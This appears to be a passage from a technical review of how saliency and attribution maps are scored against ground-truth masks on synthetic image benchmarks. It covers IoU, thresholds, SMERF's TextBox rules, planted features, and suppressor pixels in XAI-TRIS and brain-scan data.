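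A random ranking gives the baseline. Each of the 100 places in the top-n set has a 100/4,096 chance of being in the signal, so we expect 2.4 hits and an IoU near 0.012. An IoU of 0.43 is far above that. The baseline rises with the size of the signal. If the signal fills half the image, a random ranking has a precision of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.33, and if it fills nine tenths, the IoU is 0.82. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies the score to electrical waveforms, warns of this effect for disturbances that last nearly the whole recording.

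Besides random maps, useful baselines include edge detectors and the image itself, which Clark and colleagues also score. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) scores masks with the same value everywhere, using a form of IoU that accepts values between 0 and 1. A mask of all ones gets an IoU equal to the signal's share of the image.

When the signal and the distractor do not overlap, their scores constrain each other only when the signal IoU is high. A perfect signal IoU with n equal to the signal's size means that all n pixels are on the signal, so the distractor IoU must be zero. In the example, 60 signal hits leave 40 of the selected pixels, more than enough to cover all 16 distractor pixels. The remaining pixels become too few only after 84 signal hits, at a signal IoU of 0.72. Below that level, the distractor IoU can be anything from zero to its maximum, so it adds information to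 the signal IoU. A map that highlights only background also has a distractor IoU of zero, so a zero is not a good sign by itself.

The constraint disappears if the regions overlap, as they can when a distractor lies on top of the signal. For example, if all 16 distractor pixels lie inside the signal box, a perfect map has a distractor IoU of 0.16, the worst possible score. A high distractor IoU is evidence of a mistake only if the distractor mask leaves out every pixel that also belongs to the signal.

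### Where the pass mark of 0.5 comes from

Kim and colleagues use an IoU of 0.5 to separate good maps from bad ones, a standard they call lenient. If a fraction p of a map's top-n set lies on the signal, its IoU is p/(2 − p), which reaches 0.5 when p is two thirds.

The 0.5 threshold comes from object detection, in which a program draws a box around each object it finds. PASCAL VOC, an annual competition that Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe, set the threshold for a correct box at an IoU of 0.5 with the annotated box. The ImageNet competition adopted this rule but relaxed it for objects smaller than about 25 by 25 pixels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a 10 by 10 object inside a predicted box of 20 by 20. If the object is centered, the box is only five pixels too large on each side, but the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. Many signals in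 synthetic benchmarks are about this small, but saliency map evaluations usually apply the threshold without the exception for small objects.

The 0.5 threshold is a convention even in object detection, and it doesn't mark the point at which an explanation becomes correct. *Cascade R-CNN* (2019), a paper on detecting objects more precisely, describes the threshold as rather low because it admits boxes that most people would see as near misses.

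The shape of the signal also affects how hard it is to reach a given IoU. *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026), a study of electron-diffraction images, gives the IoU of two long strips of equal width w, one shifted sideways by δ pixels, as (w − δ)/(w + δ). A sideways shift of one pixel therefore lowers the IoU to 0.5 for a letter stroke three pixels wide, but only to 0.82 for a strip ten pixels wide.

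Some studies report the share of images that pass an IoU threshold instead of the average IoU. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) objects that, with a threshold of 50%, an IoU of 49.9% and one of 1% both count as zero. For boxes derived from saliency maps, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) recommends averaging the pass rates at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For a top-n set of the signal's size, these thresholds correspond to precisions of 0.46, 0.67 and 0.82.

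### Averaging over images

IoU and precision correspond exactly for a single image, but their averages over several images do not. Suppose one method has a precision of 1 on one image and 0 on another. Its IoUs are also 1 and 0, so its mean IoU is 0.5. A second method with a precision of 0.5 on both images has an IoU of 0.33 on both. Both methods have a mean precision of 0.5, but the first has a higher mean IoU.

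This can reverse a comparison. If the second method improves to a precision of 0.6 on both images, it has the higher mean precision (0.6 against 0.5) but still the lower mean IoU (0.43 against 0.5). This happens because p/(2 − p) rises faster as p grows, so the same gain in precision adds more IoU on an image where precision is already high. A mean IoU of 0.5 can correspond to any mean precision from 0.5 to 0.67. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* reports a standard deviation beside each mean, which helps to distinguish methods whose scores vary widely between images from those that score consistently.

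*Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* instead calculates a pooled IoU, by adding up the hits and misses over all images and computing a single IoU from the totals. With signals of equal size, the method with precisions of 1 and 0 has 100 hits in 200 places and a pooled IoU of 100/300 = 0.33, the same as the method with 0.5 on both images. When the signals differ in size, larger ones count for more. A method that finds all of a 900-pixel signal in one image and none of a 100-pixel signal in another has a pooled IoU of 0.82 and a mean IoU of 0.5. The two averages can also favour different settings. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), which predicts heatmaps of where a robot should act, a cut-off of 0.1 gave the best mean IoU and 0.2 the best pooled IoU, though the differences were small.

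Evaluators also have to decide which images to include. If the object is absent, its mask is empty, so n is zero, the top-n set is also empty, and the IoU is 0/0. Kim and colleagues do not calculate a score for an absent object, and *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* leaves out the undisturbed waveforms. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, counts an empty union as a perfect 1, which would inflate the average if empty unions were common. When choosing among variants of each method, Arras and colleagues use only images for which the network answered correctly. Including incorrect answers would add cases where the network may have relied on the wrong object.

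### Choosing n

In the image from the worked example, the choice of n alone determines how high a perfect map can score:

| n | Signal IoU of a perfect ranking | Signal IoU of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| 100 (the signal's size) | 1.00 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| 1,229 (above the 70th percentile) | 0.08 | 0.023 |
| 4,096 (the whole image) | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Only n = 100, the size of the signal, allows a perfect score. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason for this choice. If every map highlights the same number of pixels as the mask, the IoU measures which pixels a map highlights, not how many.

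The drawback is that n comes from the ground truth, so someone looking at a map of an ordinary photograph does not know how many of the top pixels to trust. This choice of n also assumes that the model uses the entire signal. If the model relies on only 50 of the 100 signal pixels, a correct map ranks those 50 first and fills the rest of the top 100 with pixels the model does not use. If these fall on the background, the IoU is 50/150 = 0.33, which is below the usual pass mark even though the map is correct.

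Like IoU, rank accuracy reaches 1 only if the top-n set covers every pixel of the signal, and it would be only 0.5 for this map. Yet Arras and colleagues criticise IoU for favouring maps that cover the whole object, and offer their rank accuracy as a measure without this limitation.

A fixed percentile does not require knowing the signal's size. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, count a pixel as salient if its score is above the 70th percentile of the map, which keeps 30% of the image. In a 64 by 64 image, that is 1,229 pixels, so the IoU for a 100-pixel signal cannot exceed about 0.08. The order of pixels within that 30% does not affect the IoU, so a map that ranks the signal pixels 1 to 100 scores the same as one that ranks them 1,130 to 1,229. A fixed percentile is a poor choice for small signals and makes more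 sense when the regions are large and similar in size.

White and colleagues point out another weakness, which applies for any choice of n. Their images can contain several objects that matter, and a map that covers a large one but misses the small ones scores too high. For example, if the signal consists of one object of 90 pixels and one of 10, a map whose top 100 pixels cover all of the first and none of the second has an IoU of 90/110 = 0.82. Scoring each object separately would show that the map missed the small one.

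Many studies cut the map at a score instead of a rank, so the number of pixels kept varies. Boggust and colleagues keep gradient values more than one standard deviation above the map's mean. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that best separates high values from low ones in each map. A fixed threshold is riskier because, as Choe and colleagues warn, the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the network.

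The choice of cut-off can change how methods rank. For 500 photographs of skin lesions, Aksoy scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and compared the region above a cut-off with the outline of the lesion. LIME ranked fourth of seven methods with a cut-off of 0.3, second with 0.5 and first with 0.7, because its IoU stayed at 0.157 while every other method's IoU fell as the cut-off rose. A top-n set avoids part of this problem because it depends only on the order of a map's scores. Squaring the scores, for example, changes how many of them exceed 0.3 but doesn't change their order.

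The remaining option is to compute the IoU at many values of n and report a curve. Kim and colleagues find that the IoU of an Integrated Gradients map varies considerably with n, so a curve shows whether a result depends on one convenient choice of n. To compare methods, people usually reduce the curve to its maximum or the area under it.

The highest point is optimistic because it uses the mask to pick the best n for each map. It also can't fall below 100/4,096 = 0.024 in the example, even for the worst possible ranking, because taking the whole image always gives that IoU. *Less is More* (2024) reduces the optimism by choosing the threshold for each attribution method on a separate set of images.

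The area under the IoU curve does not depend on picking a favourable cut-off or n, but it can mislead because its maximum is below 1. Aksoy computes the area over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, a range of 0.9, so a perfect map would score 0.9. LIME's IoU is constant over this range, so its area of 0.141 is nine tenths of that IoU. The maximum is much lower for a sweep over n. In the worked example, the IoU of a perfect ranking averages 0.10 over all values of n from 1 to 4,096, because most of those values are far larger than the signal. The maximum also depends on the size of the signal, so areas for small and large objects are not directly comparable.

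Neither summary fully measures how tightly a map fits the object. *ShapBPT* (2026) reports both summaries for an attribution method that follows object borders. Grad-CAM scored similarly, although its maps were visibly more blurred. The scores were probably similar because a smooth blob centred on an object has contours of every size, and one of them will fit the object reasonably well.

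## Do methods find the object that decides the label?

Kim and colleagues used the top-n overlap to test 15 saliency methods, counting variants, on networks that had learned known rules. Their framework, SMERF, includes TextBox, a set of black images with a white letter and two white boxes that never overlap one another. The letter has three options (A, B or none) and each box has two, so the researchers generate a group of images for each of the 12 combinations.

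They then wrote seven rules for labelling the images. Two are simple because a single object decides the label, the larger box in one rule and the letter in the other. The other five are complex. One gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present, and four are conditional, meaning one object determines which other object matters.

### A simple rule and a conditional rule

Under the simple rule for the larger box, the label is 1 in the six groups that contain the box, and a correct map highlights the box and avoids the other objects. In the other six groups, the label is 0 because the box is missing, so there is no object to highlight and no signal IoU to calculate. The scores for this rule therefore don't measure how well a method explains a label of 0 when the box is missing.

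In one of the conditional rules, the larger box acts as a switch. If it is present, the smaller box decides the label, which is 1 if the smaller box is there and 0 if it is not. If the larger box is absent, the letter decides, with A meaning 0 and B meaning 1. The rule gives no label to an image with neither a letter nor the larger box, so Kim and colleagues drop two groups and use the other ten. Here are four of them:

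| Objects in the image | Label | Highlight | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter A | 0 | letter | – |
| letter B, smaller box | 1 | letter | smaller box |
| letter B, larger box | 0 | larger box | letter |
| letter B, both boxes | 1 | both boxes | letter |

The letter is the signal in images without the larger box and a distractor in images with it. A method that always highlights the letter, or never does, will be wrong on some of these images.

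### Checking that the network follows the rule

The masks are correct only if the network has learned the intended rule. Kim and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 24,000 images for the larger-box rule and 150,000 for each conditional rule. They measured accuracy separately on 400 to 500 new images from each group.

For both simple rules, accuracy was 100% in every group. The network trained on the larger-box rule therefore outputs 1 both when the larger box is alone and when the letter A is beside it, so adding the letter does not change the output. It outputs 0 when the letter is alone, so removing the box from an image with both objects does change the output. For the complex rules, accuracy ranged from 90% to 100% and was lowest for images containing all three objects.

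Overall accuracy would be much weaker evidence than accuracy by group. Under the conditional rule in the table, a network that answered 1 whenever it saw the letter B, and 0 otherwise, would always be right in seven of the ten groups and always wrong in the other three.

The check covers only the network's final answer, so the letter could still change the score behind that answer without changing the answer itself. The check also treats each object as a whole, but a network could recognise the larger box from any straight edge longer than four pixels. A map that highlighted only that edge would be correct but would lose IoU for leaving out the rest of the box.

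### The results

For the simple rules, most methods had an average signal IoU above 0.5, the pass mark Kim and colleagues use. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the closely related DeConvNet. For the complex rules, no method reached 0.5 on average. The distractor IoU stayed low throughout, but this is weak evidence in the methods' favour, because a small distractor can't produce a high distractor IoU.

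The averages hide large differences between groups. Every method did badly in some groups even for the simple rules, and every method's worst group was even worse for the complex rules. A clear example is the group of images with the larger box and the letter B under the conditional rule in the table. Kim and colleagues also measured attribution share, the fraction of a map's total importance that falls inside a region. For 13 of the 15 methods, this group had the lowest share on the correct object. Most of these methods gave more importance to the letter, which had no effect on the label.

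Someone using these maps on an unfamiliar network would want to know which rule it learned. Kim and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients maps of the same image for networks trained on different rules, and nearly all the maps highlighted every object. In one image, the larger box looked like the most important object even for the network that used only the letter. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) similarly reports that people can often use explanations to confirm a misleading cue they already suspect, but seem to have trouble using them to discover an unexpected one.

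The methods also did worse on complex rules than on simple ones with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it, raised the average IoU of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad for the simple rules, but all the methods still did worse on the complex ones.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still learned the rules, with accuracies of 93% to 99%. For these images they report attribution share instead of IoU, and the scores were lower than on black backgrounds. Every method, in its worst group, put far less than half of its importance on the correct objects, even for the simple rules. Backgrounds of random noise also lowered the scores, but by less. Kim and colleagues conclude that results on black backgrounds are roughly an upper limit on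 how well the methods would do in realistic conditions.

### Could the benchmark explain the drop?

A black background makes the task easier for some methods than for others. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so black pixels also score zero. These methods can highlight only the white objects, whatever the network has learned. The four methods that did badly on the simple rules do not multiply by pixel values.

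The size of this advantage is easy to estimate. Suppose a map ignores the network and just copies the image, so that all the white pixels tie for first place. Suppose also that the letter has 100 white pixels, as many as the larger box. Here are the expected signal IoUs for images containing the larger box, with ties broken at random and no blurring:

| Objects in the image | Larger-box rule | Conditional rule |
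|---|---|---|
| larger box | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| both boxes | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| larger box, letter (A or B) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| both boxes, letter (A or B) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Average over the six groups | 0.50 | 0.57 |

A map that contains no information about the network can reach the pass mark on the simple rule, so an average just above 0.5 is poor evidence that a method has found the deciding object. But the background doesn't explain why the real methods do worse under the conditional rule than under the simple one, because the copied image does slightly better.

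The size of the deciding object is another possible explanation. The smaller box has only 16 pixels, so a few misplaced pixels lower IoU a lot. It never decides the label alone under the simple rules, but it is sometimes the only object to highlight under two of the conditional rules. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because Kim and colleagues report that no method met their standard under any of the complex rules, including the conditional rule in the table, where the smaller box is never the only object to highlight.

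A more serious problem is that the masks for conditional rules are open to dispute. For example, the image with the letter B and both boxes has the label 1. Its mask contains the two boxes, because the smaller box decides the label when the larger one is present. But if we remove the larger box, the letter B decides the label, which is still 1. The smaller box and the letter B are therefore enough to guarantee the label, just as the two boxes are.

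SHAP defines importance differently from the mask. Suppose that removing an object means painting it black, and that the network outputs 0.5 for the combinations it never saw in training. The exact Shapley values are then 0.5 for the smaller box, 0.25 for the letter and −0.25 for the larger box. Even a perfect calculation would therefore give the letter as much weight as the larger box, with the opposite sign, and would score lower because of it. Some of the apparent failures on complex rules may come from these different definitions of importance.

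The image with only the larger box and the letter B is a fairer test. Removing the box changes the label from 0 to 1, while removing the letter or changing it to an A has no effect. Under the same assumptions, the Shapley values are −0.75 for the box and 0.25 for the letter, so ranking them by absolute value would put the box first if each object's importance were spread evenly over its pixels. Most methods gave the letter more importance than the box in this group, which is the strongest evidence that they fail on conditional rules.

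### Objects pasted into photographs

Before SMERF, Yang and Kim (2019) composed images from known parts in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut out objects such as dogs and backpacks and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. The dataset has 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, so the object gives no information about the scene. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

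The pasted object is the signal for the object network and a distractor for the scene network. When Yang and Kim removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object network's improved slightly.

Yang and Kim calculated the average importance of the object's pixels, rather than IoU, and compared it between the two networks. They used the difference because a map of zeros would otherwise get a perfect score for giving the distractor no importance. Grad-CAM's saliency maps changed the most between the networks, as they should, while Guided Backpropagation's tended to stay much the same.

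A second test used only the scene network. A pasted dog should matter less to this network than the scenery it hides, so a correct map should give that region less importance when the dog is there. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed this test most often. The object still had some influence, since removing it increased the network's confidence in 86.7% of the images it classified correctly, presumably because the object had hidden useful scenery. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so their scoring did not penalize a method for showing that the object counted against the answer.

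The plain gradient was among the worst methods on TextBox. The two studies measure different things, but the black background probably explains part of the difference in results, since multiplying by pixel values helps much less in a photograph. In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. In over 80% of images, most methods still gave the region much more importance when the dog was there. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. Yang and Kim suspect that methods which depend directly on pixel values respond to the dog because it is conspicuous.

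Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, also combined objects with new backgrounds, but matched the background to the label, placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so they treated the background as the correct region to highlight. They compared each map with a mask of the background using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures are. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.075.

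A second mask was weighted by the method's own map of the background without the animal. With this mask, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest at 0.98. But the mask depends on the method being tested, so a high score shows that the method treats the background consistently, which it could do even if its maps were wrong.

The 97% accuracy shows that the network can use the background, but doesn't show that it ignores the animals. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the animal alone, the background alone, and both. A map that highlights the bird may therefore be correct even though it scores as wrong against the mask.

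### Planted features

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They gave random labels to photographs of two bird species, then altered part of every image with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A network that ignores the alteration can do no better than guess, and the chance of guessing 95% of a reasonably large test set correctly is practically zero. High accuracy therefore shows that the network uses the alteration.

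The same reasoning works when the labels are only partly random. If each photograph keeps its original label with 80% probability, a network that ignores the alteration can be right at most 80% of the time on average. A network that is reliably more accurate than that must be using the alteration, although it may also use the bird.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with fully random labels, and 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct map should place almost all of its attribution on the altered region, but no method did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have placed about 40% there, so SHAP was better than chance but still put almost a third of its attribution on pixels that could not explain the network's accuracy.

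The results depended on the kind of alteration, and SHAP assigned a larger share of its attribution to a watermark when the watermark was more visible. This is unfortunate because people need the most help with cues they can't easily see. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a network that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. A method that passes may still produce an incorrect map of the real network, but failure is a good reason to choose another method.

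Methods also detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, though a network can use either. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image from the empty space at the top, so a map that highlights this space may be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a mask of correct regions that covers everywhere any of the alterations could have changed.

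This solution doesn't work for TextBox. When the larger box is present and the smaller one is missing, the conditional rule gives the label 0 because of the missing box. That box could have been almost anywhere, so a mask that allowed for it would cover nearly the whole image. A gradient map that highlights the empty background may correctly reflect that drawing a small box there would change the network's answer. The TextBox masks don't account for this.

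Backdoor attacks, studied in security research, offer another way to plant a feature. An attacker stamps a small trigger pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class, so the network learns to predict that class whenever an image contains the trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) uses such backdoors to evaluate explanations, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) builds a benchmark on them. If adding the trigger to an ordinary image changes the network's answer, the trigger clearly matters, but the original object may matter too, because it may still shift the scores towards its own class.

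### Masks without a check on the network

The location of a shape does not show which parts of it a network uses. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) uses drawings of simple cells in nine classes, which differ in details such as a bar, a coloured border or the number of tails, and a tenth class with no cell. The masks separate the distinguishing detail from the rest of the cell, and a saliency map has to give the detail high scores and the rest of the cell moderate ones.

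Recall was generally low because most maps marked the edges of the cell and left its body blank. But the masks cover what the designers considered important, and a network that can recognise a cell by its border doesn't need the body, so some of the missing pixels may not belong in a correct map. In TextBox, comparing the groups at least shows which whole objects matter.

*A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) describes a dataset that is meant to specify how much each object matters. The images contain circles, squares and crosses, and the target is a number computed from the count of each shape, using weights such as 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. A network that predicts the target accurately must have learned something equivalent to those weights, so they serve as the correct importance of each shape. The researchers checked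 this by comparing the weights with LIME's explanations, which they assumed to be accurate. The comparison therefore can't test LIME, and it supports the weights only if LIME is already known to be right.

### Newer networks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, but many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much information each patch should take from the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven more recent designs, most of them transformers, using 1,000 photographs with outlined objects.

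The best method on one type of network was often poor on another. Rankings of the methods by the pointing game had an average correlation of 0.35 between networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Grad-CAM placed 58% of its importance inside the object for the convolutional network and 56% for a standard vision transformer, but only 27% for a transformer with a simplified form of attention. A random map would place 18% there. Results from small convolutional networks are therefore a poor guide to which method to use on a transformer.

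No method scored by attribution share placed more than 60% of its importance inside the object on any of the networks. The rest may still have been placed correctly, because nobody had checked whether the networks relied only on the objects. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for vision transformers, also scores maps against marked objects, and the same caution applies to its scores.

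*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) provides stronger masks. Its six classes are filled or empty circles, squares and triangles, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes share the same backgrounds, so the scenery can't help predict the label, and the test images use backgrounds the networks haven't seen. Four networks, including a transformer called Swin-Tiny, reached around 99% accuracy, so the shape must account for nearly all of that accuracy.

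Domeniconi and colleagues use these images mainly to test which evaluation scores can be trusted when there is no mask. They check which scores agree with how closely each map matches the mask. Their own score, which combines a deletion test with measures of how compact and how stable the map is, agreed best. On ordinary photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.44 for VGG11, an older convolutional network, and 0.17 for Swin-Tiny, which uses attention. But it also scored 0.18 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, so attention can't be the only reason for the lower scores.

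Domeniconi and colleagues' task uses a simple rule in SMERF's sense, because one shape decides the label. Nishankar and colleagues use photographs with no known rule. Neither study compares simple rules with conditional ones, so neither shows whether the drop that Kim and colleagues found in convolutional networks also occurs in transformers.

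## What happens when the distractor helps the model?

A network that learns a TextBox rule can ignore the distractor without losing accuracy. Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin has built three benchmarks in which pixels with no signal, called suppressors, can help the model because they share noise with the pixels that contain the signal. All three base their masks on the data rather than the model, so a map can score badly for highlighting a suppressor that the model relies on.

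None of the three papers reports IoU. The benchmark of brain scans uses top-n precision, which can be converted to IoU for a single image, and XAI-TRIS gives top-n precision in an appendix. The other scores in this section use the whole map or a different cut-off, so they cannot be compared with IoU.

### Two blobs that overlap

Wilming and colleagues extend the two-pixel case to images of 8 by 8 pixels in the same paper that introduced it. The signal pattern has one blob in the upper left corner and one, with the opposite sign, in the lower left. The distractor pattern has blobs in the upper left and upper right. So the upper left corner contains both patterns, the lower left only the signal, and the upper right only the distractor. Random noise, correlated between pixels, covers the whole image.

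Each image is a weighted sum of the signal, the distractor and noise. The signal is faint even in the clearest of the five settings, where it has a weight of 0.08 and the distractor and noise have weights of 0.46 each. For each setting, the researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each and tested them on the other 200. In the clearest setting, the classifiers were almost always right.

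The main score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random pixel inside the mask ranks above a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for maps that describe the whole data set, in the clearest setting:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Covariance pattern, feature importance ranking measure, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | close to 1 |
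| Correlation between each pixel and the output | somewhat lower, and more variable |
| SHAP, relevance propagation, Deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of relevance propagation) | moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance | about 0.6 |

Permutation importance shuffles one pixel's values among the images and measures how much worse the model does. It tends to highlight only a few pixels, which lowers its AUROC. A second score, the precision among pixels above a high cut-off, does not penalise highlighting so few pixels, but it ranked the methods similarly.

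In an example data set, relevance propagation and permutation importance gave the distractor-only corner much more importance than the signal-only corner. A simplified version with one pixel per corner shows how this can happen. Let s be the label, 1 or −1, and let r be the distractor. Both have a variance of 1, and each pixel also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The weights below belong to the best linear classifier, scaled so that the largest is 1 in size:

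| Corner | Pixel value | Weight | Size of weight × standard deviation | Covariance pattern, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | s + 4r + noise | 0.52 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Lower left | −s + noise | −1 | 1.4 | −1 |
| Upper right | 4r + noise | −0.48 | 2.0 | 0 |

The upper right pixel has about half the weight of the lower left one, but its value varies about three times as much, so it usually changes the output more. Relevance propagation multiplies the weight by the pixel's value, and permutation importance swaps the value for one from another image, so both favour pixels that vary a lot. The distractor-only corner scores higher because the distractor is strong, even though the corner contains no information about the label.

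The covariance pattern's success is expected because the method estimates covariances, and in linear data like these, the mask contains exactly the pixels that covary with the label. Calculating the covariance between each pixel and the label could give a similar score without any model. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about whether pattern methods describe a model correctly.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution also scored best on single images, but their maps closely matched their averages over all images and barely resembled the image being explained. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. That could do harm when the signal's position varies between images, though not when it is fixed.

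### Smoothed noise in XAI-TRIS

XAI-TRIS, by Clark and colleagues, uses larger images, non-linear tasks and, in one task, a signal that moves. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, as in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

| Task | Label 0 | Label 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T shape near the top left | L shape near the bottom right | both positions |
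| Multiplicative | the same T, but rescaling the noise beneath it | the same L, also rescaling the noise | both positions |
| Moving shape | T at a random place and rotation | L at a random place and rotation | the shape in that image |
| XOR | T and L both added or both subtracted | one added, the other subtracted | both shapes |

In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask includes the empty position because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

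Clark and colleagues describe the masks for the three tasks with fixed shapes as equivalent to the association standard. For XOR, this is wrong if the standard applies to each pixel separately. Each shape is added to half the images with each label, so only the combination of shapes is informative, as in the earlier example of two matching pixels.

Each task has three types of background: white noise (independent in every pixel), smoothed noise, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. Each combination of task and background has 40,000 images.

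Smoothing the noise turns background pixels near a shape into suppressors, which have no association with the label but make the shape much easier to detect. In white noise, the pixels around a shape carry no information about the noise beneath it. The researchers smooth the noise by replacing each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, using bell-shaped weights with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Nearby pixels then share most of their noise. Away from the image's edges, two pixels D apart have a correlation of exp(−D²/400), which is 0.94 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.37 at 20. Subtracting a background pixel from a shape pixel 5 pixels away therefore removes about 88% of the noise variance and leaves the signal.

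The classifiers' accuracy suggests that they take advantage of this. In the linear task, a linear classifier was right 89.7% of the time on white noise with a signal weight of 0.03, and 100% of the time on smoothed noise with a lower weight of 0.02. The difference in signal weight was larger in an 8 by 8 pixel version of the benchmark, where a weight of 0.18 gave 88.9% accuracy on white noise and a weight of 0.0125 gave 99.9% on smoothed noise.

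### What the scores show, and why an edge filter can win

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on up to three kinds of model: a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They kept only images that all the models for a task classified correctly. Their main scores are attribution share and the earth mover's distance, which measures how far a map's importance would have to move to match the mask.

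In most combinations of task and model, the maps matched the mask less well on smoothed noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest for attribution share in the moving-shape task. No method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task and, with the fully connected network, in XOR. They did worse when the shape moved, as one would expect if they mostly reproduce patterns from the training data. LIME did badly on the 64 by 64 images but better on the smaller ones.

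Besides suppressors, differences in signal weight may also have contributed to the drop. Clark and colleagues chose the weight separately for each background so that the models reached at least 80% accuracy. In the moving-shape task, it was 0.575 on white noise but only 0.375 on smoothed noise. The higher weight made the shapes more conspicuous on white noise, which helps any method that responds to conspicuous pixels. Clark and colleagues advise taking the moving-shape results "with a pinch of salt" because the shapes stand out more than most objects in real images.

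A later experiment by Gjølbye and colleagues removes this difference. They kept the signal weight at 0.2 in the XOR task and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Scores got worse for every method they tested except their own, PatternLocal. This is better evidence that background correlations cause the drop.

Clark and colleagues also scored maps made without using the model. One came from a Laplace filter, an edge detector that responds where a pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. On smoothed noise, it beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving-shape and XOR tasks. For the fully connected network in the moving-shape task, it scored best.

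The filter does well because smoothed noise changes so little from one pixel to the next that the shape's edges stand out. Its success shows how easy it is to match the mask by looking at the image. A method that scores lower may still describe the model better, since a network that subtracts the surrounding noise does depend on it. But a reader who wants only the pixels informative about the label would often be better off with the edge filter.

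Attribution methods do better on top-n precision, the score closest to IoU. Most of them beat the model-ignorant maps in most combinations of task and model, although the two were about level for the convolutional network on the 8 by 8 images. The claim that attribution methods often do no better than an edge filter therefore depends partly on which score is used.

Maps also varied a lot between models, even ones with similar accuracy. In the moving-shape task, maps for the convolutional network matched the masks much better than those for the fully connected one. Clark and colleagues warn that users may not expect this, though the maps may all be correct if the networks use different pixels. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, has since adopted the XAI-TRIS images.

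### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

People often want explanations for medical images, which look nothing like tetrominoes on noise. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds artificial lesions to real brain scans. The scans are slices of 270 by 270 pixels from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. Each slice gets three to five lesions, which resemble the bright spots doctors see in ageing brains.

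The label depends on the lesions' shape. The researchers blur random noise, turn it into black and white blobs, and measure how compact each blob is:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle has a compactness of 1. Blobs above 0.8 count as regular and those below 0.4 as irregular, and the rest are discarded. All the lesions in a slice are of the same kind, and the mask consists of their pixels. The score is top-n precision, with n equal to the number of pixels in the mask.

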